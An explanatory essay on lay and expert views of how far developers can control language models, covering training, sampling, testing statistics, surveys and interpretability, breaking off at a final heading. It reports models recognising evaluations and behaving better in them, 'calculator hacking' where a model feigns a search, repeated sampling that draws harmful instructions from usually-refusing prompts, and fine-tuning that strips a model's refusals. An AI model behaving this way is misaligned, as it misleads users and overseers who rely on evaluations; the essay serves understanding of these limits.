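# Why lay and expert judgments diverge on how controllable language model behaviour is

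## What it means to control a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from probabilities it learned in training. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are built on language models. When a chatbot misbehaves, many people assume that its developer could have prevented the behaviour or can now fix it. Many specialists who build and study these systems say that developers can influence a model's behaviour but cannot guarantee it. This disagreement affects whom people blame for failures, what legislators ask of companies and how much people trust the products. It arises partly because people use the word "control" for several different powers over a system.

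In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that an AI support bot had generated both the email and the policy, an error that specialists call a hallucination. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and the company's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit.

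Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that the mess "could have been avoided". Others whom Goldman quoted treated such errors as part of the technology. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara sells tools against hallucination, called it a problem the industry still has to solve. These positions are closer than they look, because Kozyrkov also started from the premise that AI makes mistakes. She objected that Anysphere's leaders had put a bot in front of customers, under a human name, as if it made no mistakes.

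### Stopping, steering and guaranteeing

Control of a language model can mean three things. Stopping means withdrawing a system or restricting what it may do. Steering means changing how it usually behaves. Guaranteeing means ensuring that it never does a given thing.

Anysphere could have stopped its bot at any time, or had a person approve each reply before it went out. It could also have steered the bot, for instance by giving it the text of the company's real policies and instructing it to pass unfamiliar questions to staff, which would probably have made invented policies rarer. But nobody knows how to guarantee that a bot which composes its own replies will never state something false about the company. So "they should have prevented this" and "nobody can rule this out" can both be true, because Anysphere had the power to stop or restrict the bot but could not have guaranteed its behaviour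 while it was free to answer.

These senses overlap, because a developer can always guarantee against an error by withdrawing the product or some part of it. Most disputes are about how much steering and restriction a company owed its users, given that some errors would remain. A Canadian tribunal considered this question after Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. *AI Gone Wild*, by the law firm Manatt, quotes the tribunal's finding that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Reasonable care is a standard for steering and restricting, and people apply it after the failure, when hindsight may make the failure look more foreseeable than it was.

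### From training to reply

Whether a developer can steer a behaviour, and how firmly, depends on where in the system it comes from. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a working account of the stages, from pretraining through fine-tuning to the product that surrounds the finished model.

In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The developer chooses the text, the size of the model and the procedure, but not which regularities the weights end up encoding, so it has only loose control over any particular behaviour. Pretraining is also the slowest stage to revise, since a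 change in the text reaches users only after a new training run. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so an ordinary conversation does not change them.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material. Developers show the model examples of good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they also use people's ratings of the model's answers to build a reward signal, a score that further training pushes the model to raise. Lin argues that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is a mistake to picture the result, as many people do, as a detachable layer of good manners over a neutral core. Fine-tuning is much faster than pretraining and often has a strong average effect, but it can also change behaviour the developer did not intend to change.

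*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff first clearly saw the habit in November 2025, when ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later they noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". The reward signal for that personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped" to the conditions that produced them. Some of the model's outputs then went into later fine-tuning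 data, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI's attempts to fix the problem show how differently the methods of control work. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, perhaps because its writers did not trust that stating it once would be enough.

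An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and reverse the change just as fast. OpenAI published a command that let Codex users remove the goblin instruction. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It adds text for the model to condition on, which makes some continuations more probable and others less so, usually without reducing any probability to zero.

After the model returns a set of probabilities for the next token, a separate sampling rule picks one token. The operator can have the rule take the most probable token every time or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random draws are one reason identical prompts can give different answers. A setting called temperature (T) moves between these two methods. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low T concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens.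 Changing the temperature works at once and has a predictable effect on variety, but it gives much less control over truth. If the most likely continuation is an invented login policy, a low temperature will make the model produce it more consistently.

Filters are separate programs that check a user's message before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. Operators can add or remove them without retraining the model. A filter that blocks every reply containing a certain word guarantees that the word never reaches the user, but a reply can still express the same idea in other words. A filter meant to block a meaning, such as any false statement about company policy, has to recognise that meaning, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

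The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is censored in two ways, according to Lin. Fine-tuning built some political censorship into the weights, and filters on the official app's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Because DeepSeek published the weights, independent groups could fine-tune the model on the suppressed answers and reduce its refusals. Publishing the weights also makes a model harder to stop, because a company can close its own app but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

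Control over a language model is sometimes divided between companies. A business that licenses a chatbot from a vendor, a common arrangement according to Manatt, can typically choose the prompt, some of the filters and the tasks it gives the chatbot, but it had no part in the pretraining. The claim that "the maker could have prevented it" may therefore be true of the business and false of the model's developer, or the reverse.

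### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Since none of these levers fixes the output exactly, developers test the assembled system and count failures. Suppose that a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

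*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simple rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication. After n operations without it, where n is above 30, the complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. By the same rule, if a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate of deployed models by their volume of use to estimate the number of incidents. Across 100 million conversations a day, with at most one failure in each, a rate of up to 3 in 10,000 would produce up to 30,000 failures a day.

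That figure is an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the developer cannot tell which from the clean tests alone. To bring the limit down to one failure a day at the same volume, the developer would need 300 million clean tests. If it then retrains the model or rewrites the prompt, strictly speaking it has to start the count again, because those tests were run on a different system.

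Testing provides good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what clean results support. If a model produces a certain harm once in every hundred relevant prompts, 299 independent tests will reveal it at least once with 95 per cent probability. But if one model fails once in 1,000 prompts and another fails half as often, a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. A popular chatbot handles so many prompts that rare failures happen every day.

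All of this assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same mix of prompts that real users will send. The assumption fails for unusual prompts because the test set contains few or none of them. It fails more thoroughly for hostile prompts because an attacker searches for prompts that make the model fail, rather than drawing them at random, then repeats them and passes them on. An average over ordinary conversations puts no limit on what an attacker will find.

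In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic sampled many answers to the same prompt and found that prompts a model nearly always refuses can still occasionally produce harmful instructions. If a prompt does so once in 200 attempts, a single test will almost certainly miss it, but someone who tries it 1,000 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of success. The researchers then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in samples of 900 to forecast the risk across 90,000 prompts, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These results are limited to cases where the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones and attackers do not adapt.

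The other approach is to make the tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 per cent of comparable cases, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It also avoids a weakness of conventional tests, which is that models can recognise them and may behave better in them than in real use. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations.

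Even so, one forecast was far too low. The team expected "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; by the arithmetic above, the chance of seeing it at least once is about one in ten.

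*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has thought to count. It treats the problem like estimating how likely the next animal a naturalist sees is to belong to a new species. The method gives a running upper bound on the probability that the next session will bring a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound as often as it likes and stop testing once the bound is low enough. The basic version again assumes that test inputs come from real use, but an extension allows for known differences between test inputs and real use. This is perhaps as close to a guarantee as testing can come, but the developer still gets only a small probability, stated with a margin of error.

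### Systems that act

The Cursor bot only wrote emails. Systems of late 2026 also run commands, edit files and send requests to other programs, so control has to cover what they do as well as what they write. The failures Li and colleagues have in mind include deleting an important database, leaking secret keys to online services, and installing malicious software. Unlike a false statement, which does harm when someone believes it, deleting a database does harm before anyone has read anything.

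Such systems, usually called agents, are also harder to test. One task can involve hundreds of actions, many of which depend on files and services outside the conversation. If a developer tests an unreleased agent on live systems, the test may cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the responses of the outside systems. When this model had access to the original code and to records of past actions, another model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance.

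Limiting an agent's access provides a firmer kind of control. If an agent has no credentials for a database and no way to obtain them, it cannot delete that database, whatever text the model produces. Ordinary access rules outside the model enforce this limit, but they also prevent every useful task that needs the same access. When an agent does damage through access it never needed, lay people may be right that someone could have prevented it.

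### Lay people and experts

Here, lay people are those without professional knowledge of AI, and experts are those who research or build it. Studies separate the two groups by different criteria, such as occupation, publications or attendance at a conference, and their results depend on which they use. The Cursor affair shows how blurred the line can be. The angry customers were mostly software developers, who have technical training but do not necessarily know how a language model works, and the sharpest statement that the company could have avoided the problem came from a former chief decision scientist at Google. Lin makes a related point about folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology. "Folk" describes the explanation, not the sophistication of the person who holds it, so a researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical one.

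## What surveys of the public and of specialists show

Surveys give only indirect evidence of whether the public and AI experts think a developer can control what its model does. Pollsters have instead asked Americans how a chatbot produces an answer, how much say they have over AI in their own lives, and what they expect from much more powerful systems. They have put some of the same questions to AI experts.

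### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. One question asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the public dataset, found that 45 per cent thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 per cent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a human wrote each answer. Only 28 per cent chose the accurate option, which was that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

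The three wrong answers all imply firmer control than developers have. If a chatbot read its answers from a database or followed a script, someone could correct a false entry about a refund policy or delete the offending line. A developer could then guarantee that the error never came back, and a repeat would look like carelessness. In total, 72 per cent of respondents chose one of the three wrong answers. The poll did not measure whether they drew these conclusions, and a person can choose "database" without having thought about who maintains it.

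The figure has other limitations. Many chatbots search the web or a company's documents before they reply, so people who chose the database were not entirely wrong, even though the model still composes its reply piece by piece. Searchlight's published analysis concentrated on attitudes to AI, so the finding rests on a single question that the pollsters left in the dataset for others to examine. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, against about 2 for a simple random sample of that size, which suggests the weighting had to correct a fairly unbalanced sample. Correcting for these limitations would be unlikely to raise the figure from 28 per cent to a majority.

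A companion question asked how AI systems learn to write. 39 per cent correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 per cent that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23 per cent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. So only a third of Americans thought the systems were programmed in the ordinary sense. More people answered this question correctly than the one about how the systems reply, so at least 11 per cent must have known that the systems learn from text but been wrong about how they answer questions. Perhaps they think the systems store the text and look it up later.

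Frequent chatbot users were more likely to know how the systems learn. But when asked what happens after a prompt, only 27 per cent of regular users were right and 44 per cent chose the database answer, almost the same as everyone else. This is not very surprising, because users see the finished reply but not the probabilities behind it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Searchlight question in 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the nearest counterpart, a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48 per cent right on average, when guessing would average 50 per cent. Daily users averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. An online research firm recruited the sample by quota rather than at random,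 so the exact levels are uncertain, but the gap between daily users' confidence and their scores is too wide for the sampling method to explain.

Some other survey questions test vocabulary rather than understanding. YouGov (2026) found that 34 per cent of Americans, and 41 per cent of daily AI users, knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model). In the Searchlight data, 51 per cent knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate, while 21 per cent thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind. The reanalysis concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but a person may well have caught a chatbot inventing something without knowing the specialists' word for it.

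### Control over AI in one's own life

The Searchlight and Rutgers surveys covered only the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the public with specialists, using a survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and another of 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and each had to confirm that they lived in the United States and did work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of the experts may never have trained a model. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, which represent only those who replied.

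Both groups answered two questions about control, whose wording appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). The first was "How much control do you think you have" in whether AI "is used in your life?" For the second, respondents chose between "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", being comfortable with their current amount of control, and not being sure. The table shows the results alongside the other items in the two surveys that come closest to covering the behaviour of AI systems.

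| Pew item, 2024 | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Have "not too much" or no control in whether AI plays a part in their lives | 59% | 46% |
| Would like more control | 55% | 57% |
| Comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Not sure how much control they want | 26% | 4% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very likely that AI will think on its own within 20 years | 40% | 25% |
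| Extremely or very likely that AI will cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |

The two questions behind the first row measure a person's power to keep AI out of their own life, so the row is not evidence that most Americans consider AI uncontrollable. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents the questions as part of the debate over whether people can opt out of AI. A person's power to opt out can be low precisely because somebody else's power is high. A job applicant whom an employer screens with a chatbot has almost no say in whether it is used, and may also believe that the chatbot's maker decides every word it produces. An engineer at an AI company might report having plenty of choice about when to use AI at home, but no way to guarantee what the company's model will say.

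The experts' answers are a further hint that the question has little to do with models. Experts at private companies and universities presumably differ in how closely they work with commercial systems, yet nearly equal shares, 46 and 47 per cent respectively, reported little or no control. When Pew Research Center asked the public the same two questions again in 2025, 57 per cent reported little or no control and 61 per cent wanted more.

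Answers about control also depend heavily on wording. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 79 per cent of registered voters felt that they controlled technology and 20 per cent felt that technology controlled them. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 14 per cent of adults said they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI enters their lives. The polls surveyed different groups, but the larger difference is probably that the first offered two choices about technology in general and the second offered a five-step scale about AI.

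The lower rows of the table are more informative. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information, the failure involved in the Cursor and Air Canada cases. But 48 per cent of the experts thought it not too likely or not at all likely that AI would come to think on its own within 20 years, against 22 per cent of the public. This conflicts with the simple view that lay people think AI is obedient and experts think it is unruly. The answers still don't measure how controllable either group thinks AI is, since a system might think on its own and accept correction, and people can do major harm with a system that does exactly what they tell it.

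### Specialists and the off switch

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked specialists about control more directly. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 35 per cent agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The mean rating for this statement was 2.93 among academics and 2.71 among people in industry, both slightly towards disagreement, and 1.29 among AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

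Most of these specialists would not endorse the statement, even though it concerns stopping an AI, which is usually the easiest kind of control for a developer to claim. The word "always" may partly explain this, because a single plausible exception, such as published weights that strangers have copied, is reason enough to disagree. The statement also does not specify which AIs it covers. Several of the other statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and engineering research, so many respondents probably had future systems in mind. A researcher could reject the statement and still accept that Anysphere was able to switch off its support bot.

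Field found that the answers formed two clusters of beliefs. People who agreed that AI can always be turned off also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. They tended to want AGI sooner and to see AI as comparable to other software. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. Respondents with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They were more likely to work on AI safety and to know its theoretical literature.

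These are clusters of opinions rather than two camps of respondents. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many specialists held a mixture of views. For instance, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

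The figure for safety researchers needs the most caution. Each of Field's means for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, and the group made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, so it almost certainly consisted of seven people on these items. If so, their ratings of the turn-off statement add up to nine, which means that either five people strongly disagreed and two disagreed, or six strongly disagreed and one was neutral. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the distance from the other groups. Given the whole sample's standard deviation of 1.32, a mean of seven ratings has a standard error of about 0.5, and the gap from the academics is 1.6. Recruitment is a greater concern than chance. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, and people from one programme may share a reading list and a way of talking about risk.

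Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could easily explain their familiarity with the term. Field's own experiment lends little support to the unfamiliarity explanation. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their views changed too little to establish an effect. However, reading a passage for less than five minutes is a weak substitute for knowing the research.

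### Which knowledge goes with worry

Bryson Gillette looked for a similar link among the public in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 US adults surveyed in late September and early October 2025. The pollsters asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do various things, and counted how many of 16 answers were correct. They rated 24 per cent of respondents high in knowledge (12 or more correct), 61 per cent moderate (8 to 11) and 15 per cent low (7 or fewer).

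Respondents then read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and judged possible reasons for not developing it. Among high scorers, 77 per cent considered "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason, compared with 66 per cent of moderate scorers and 52 per cent of low scorers. Taken at face value, the results suggest that lay people who know more about what AI can do are more likely to take loss of control seriously, which would bring them closer to Field's safety researchers.

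The pollsters' scoring method explains some of this. To get every answer right, a respondent had to say that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half answered the deception item correctly, and even fewer answered the shutdown item correctly. Anyone who believes both things has already accepted much of the case that AI is hard to control, so the score partly measures the opinion it is supposed to explain. Low scorers were also less likely to endorse reasons of any kind. They trailed high scorers by up to 17 points on the benefits of superhuman AI, although the gaps on risks were larger, at 16 to 31 points. All respondents had also just read that critics warn of extreme risks.

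Other signs of expertise pointed the opposite way. Frequent users, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, and people in the technology industry tended to have views similar to the low scorers'. Support for unrestricted development of advanced AI was 52 per cent among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 46 per cent among self-rated experts and 39 per cent among low scorers. Support for regulation was broad in all these groups.

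Whether more knowledgeable people worry more about AI depends on how a survey identifies them. High scorers on a capabilities quiz and researchers from a safety fellowship were more concerned about losing control of AI than the people they were compared with. Self-rated experts were less worried, as were Pew's conference authors when asked about major harm. A statement that "experts" consider AI hard to control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which experts and which AI. The date of the survey also matters. Field warns that progress in AI can invalidate results from a few years earlier, and Pew surveyed its experts in 2024.

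### Fear of losing control of a programmed machine

The results for the public seem to contradict each other. Most Americans picture a chatbot as something that retrieves or recites what people put into it, yet most also see loss of control as a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The two views are only partly held by different people. In the Searchlight poll, 72 per cent chose a wrong account of how AI responds to a prompt, and in the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 66 per cent said loss of control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. If both samples represent the adult population of autumn 2025, at least 38 per cent of Americans would have given both answers.

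A better explanation is that the questions are about different things: the Searchlight item describes an exchange with an existing chatbot, while the other survey's question concerns a hypothetical system that outperforms humanity. A person can think that today's products recite and that future ones might not. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which type of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and only 8 per cent robots and science fiction. Chatbots were the most common answer by far, but more than two thirds said something else, so most people probably do not think of ChatGPT when asked about "AI".

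People may also have a different loss of control in mind, since a machine that follows its maker's instructions perfectly can still be beyond everyone else's control. In the same survey on superhuman AI, 65 per cent saw the concentration of power in its creators as a good reason not to develop it, almost exactly as many as chose the danger of systems that nobody can control. Taken literally, these fears are nearly opposite, because the first is that developers will have too much control and the second is that they will have none. Many respondents must have endorsed both, either because they think either outcome is possible or because they were agreeing that the technology is dangerous without distinguishing between the reasons. Pew's finding that most Americans feel they have little say over AI in their lives fits the fear of powerful developers at least as well as the fear of uncontrollable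 systems.

People can picture AI as a programmed machine and still worry about it without contradicting themselves, since they know that ordinary software fails and that its makers sometimes lose track of what it does. Searchlight's dataset covers both attitudes to AI and beliefs about how it works, so an analyst could check whether people who picture AI as a database worry less than people who know that it predicts words. That would be better evidence than any comparison between separate polls.

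### The question that remains

None of these surveys asks both the public and specialists whether developers can control how their models behave. Pew asked both groups about their personal control and about the distant future. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public on whether AI systems could have experiences and on what developers should do about it, such as putting safeguards in place, which is a separate question from what developers can do. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also compares the public with practitioners, but it focuses mainly on subjective questions, on which opinions tend to resist change, and less on claims that evidence could settle. How firmly a developer can steer a model is at least partly an empirical question.

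Pollsters have a practical reason to avoid the subject. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that she would not put jargon into a survey question if many respondents would struggle with it, which would rule out terms such as fine-tuning and system prompt. But a pollster could, without using such terms, describe a chatbot that has told a customer something false and ask whether the company that built it could make sure this never happened again, could only make it rarer, or could only switch the chatbot off. Specialists could answer the same question.

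The evidence about the public differs in kind from the evidence about specialists. For the public, it consists mostly of beliefs about how chatbots work, which seem to imply that people expect chatbots to be firmly controlled. For specialists, it consists of what they write about their own systems and a few survey answers about future ones. The two groups may well differ, but nobody has measured by how much, or how much of the difference would remain if both were thinking of the same chatbot and the same kind of control.

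## Expectations carried over from ordinary software

Lay and expert judgments may differ partly because of people's experience with other programs. People have learned from decades of software updates that a bug can do serious harm and that its maker can find and fix it. Some people who explain AI to outsiders argue that this lesson holds for a banking app but is misleading for a language model. They are referring to five beliefs: faults lie in the code, a programmer can find them by reading it, a fixed fault stays fixed, the same input gives the same output, and a developer can build a program to meet a specification.

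Each belief is partly wrong when applied to language models, but the argument against them is overstated in places. The belief about repeatability is the closest to being true.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most chatbots vary their answers because of random sampling. An operator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the most probable token always comes next, but the replies can still differ. In tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to identical prompts about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Meta's llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

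The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes the variation to the way servers group requests. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers, so a user's reply depends very slightly on how busy the service is. An earlier common explanation was that the parts of a graphics processor finish their sums in an unpredictable order. The rounding differences usually have no effect on the reply, but when two tokens are almost equally probable they can change which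 one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different text.

The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

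Reusing earlier calculations can also make a model's output vary. To save time, servers reuse calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. This particularly helps agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment that sent requests one at a time to rule out the effect of batches. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every recorded probability. With it switched on, one small model took a different course in 37.4 per cent of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5 per cent when its weights were stored in a more compressed form. For an agent, one changed token can alter a command, and the result of that command shapes every later step. When the researchers restored the server's stored calculations to the same state, each way of running the model gave exactly repeatable results. In a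 separate test on school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

The same input can give the same output if "input" includes the state of the server, which the user can't see and the operator usually doesn't record. Most chatbot services, as companies run them, don't meet the expectation of repeatable output, but a system can if its operator accepts the trade-offs involved. An operator can also keep random sampling and fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the sampling and leaves the rounding differences in place.

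*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but a negligible one on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. Rounding alone would therefore rarely turn a very improbable harmful reply into a likely one. Exact repetition also doesn't show how a model will respond when a customer asks the same question in slightly different words. It helps with control mainly in investigations, because an engineer who can replay a failure exactly can change one thing at a time and see what makes it go away.

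### Where the fault lies

When Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, the code that ran the model was probably working as its programmers intended. The invented policy came from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and reading them like code would reveal nothing. Reading the training data is also impractical. FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, contains about 15 trillion tokens, and one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to finish it.

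Those who make the software argument often conclude that nobody can work out which data caused a failure. In late 2026 that is still nearly true of a single bad reply, but it is too strong as a general claim. The surest test would be to remove an example from the training data, train the model again and compare the results. As this is far too expensive to do for every example, researchers estimate the answer with influence functions. The estimated effect of a training example z on the model's output x is:

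influence(z, x) ≈ −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The two gradients, ∇L, measure how small changes in the weights would change the loss on x and on z, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The result estimates how much the loss on x would change if z had counted for slightly more in training, so a negative value means z made the output x more probable. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

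Checking such estimates still takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to validate its results, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. After a damaging failure, a company and its critics would both have a motive to do so. Even a correct list of influential examples is not enough to fix a model, because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out, the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to train it on next.

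Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carried more information. The method helped Anthropic's staff diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, including cases where the activations indicated that the model had recognised a test but its written output did not mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm the findings by other means.

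Two leading research teams no longer mainly aim to read a model from end to end, as a programmer might read a small program. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team moved from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely towards safety work likely to be useful sooner, including root-cause analysis of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also warns that the reasoning a model writes out is becoming a less complete record of how it reached its answer. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

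OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin habit is the clearest success in tracing a fault, and it used neither method. Staff compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others from the same task that did not, and checked which reward signal scored the first kind higher. This was possible because the habit was common, had an obvious word to search for, and arose in training that OpenAI had recorded. Even so, staff included the creatures in their first check only because a safety researcher had come across a few mentions and asked them to. A rare failure with no distinctive wording would be much harder to trace, and an outsider without the training records could not have done this analysis.

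### Fixes and specifications

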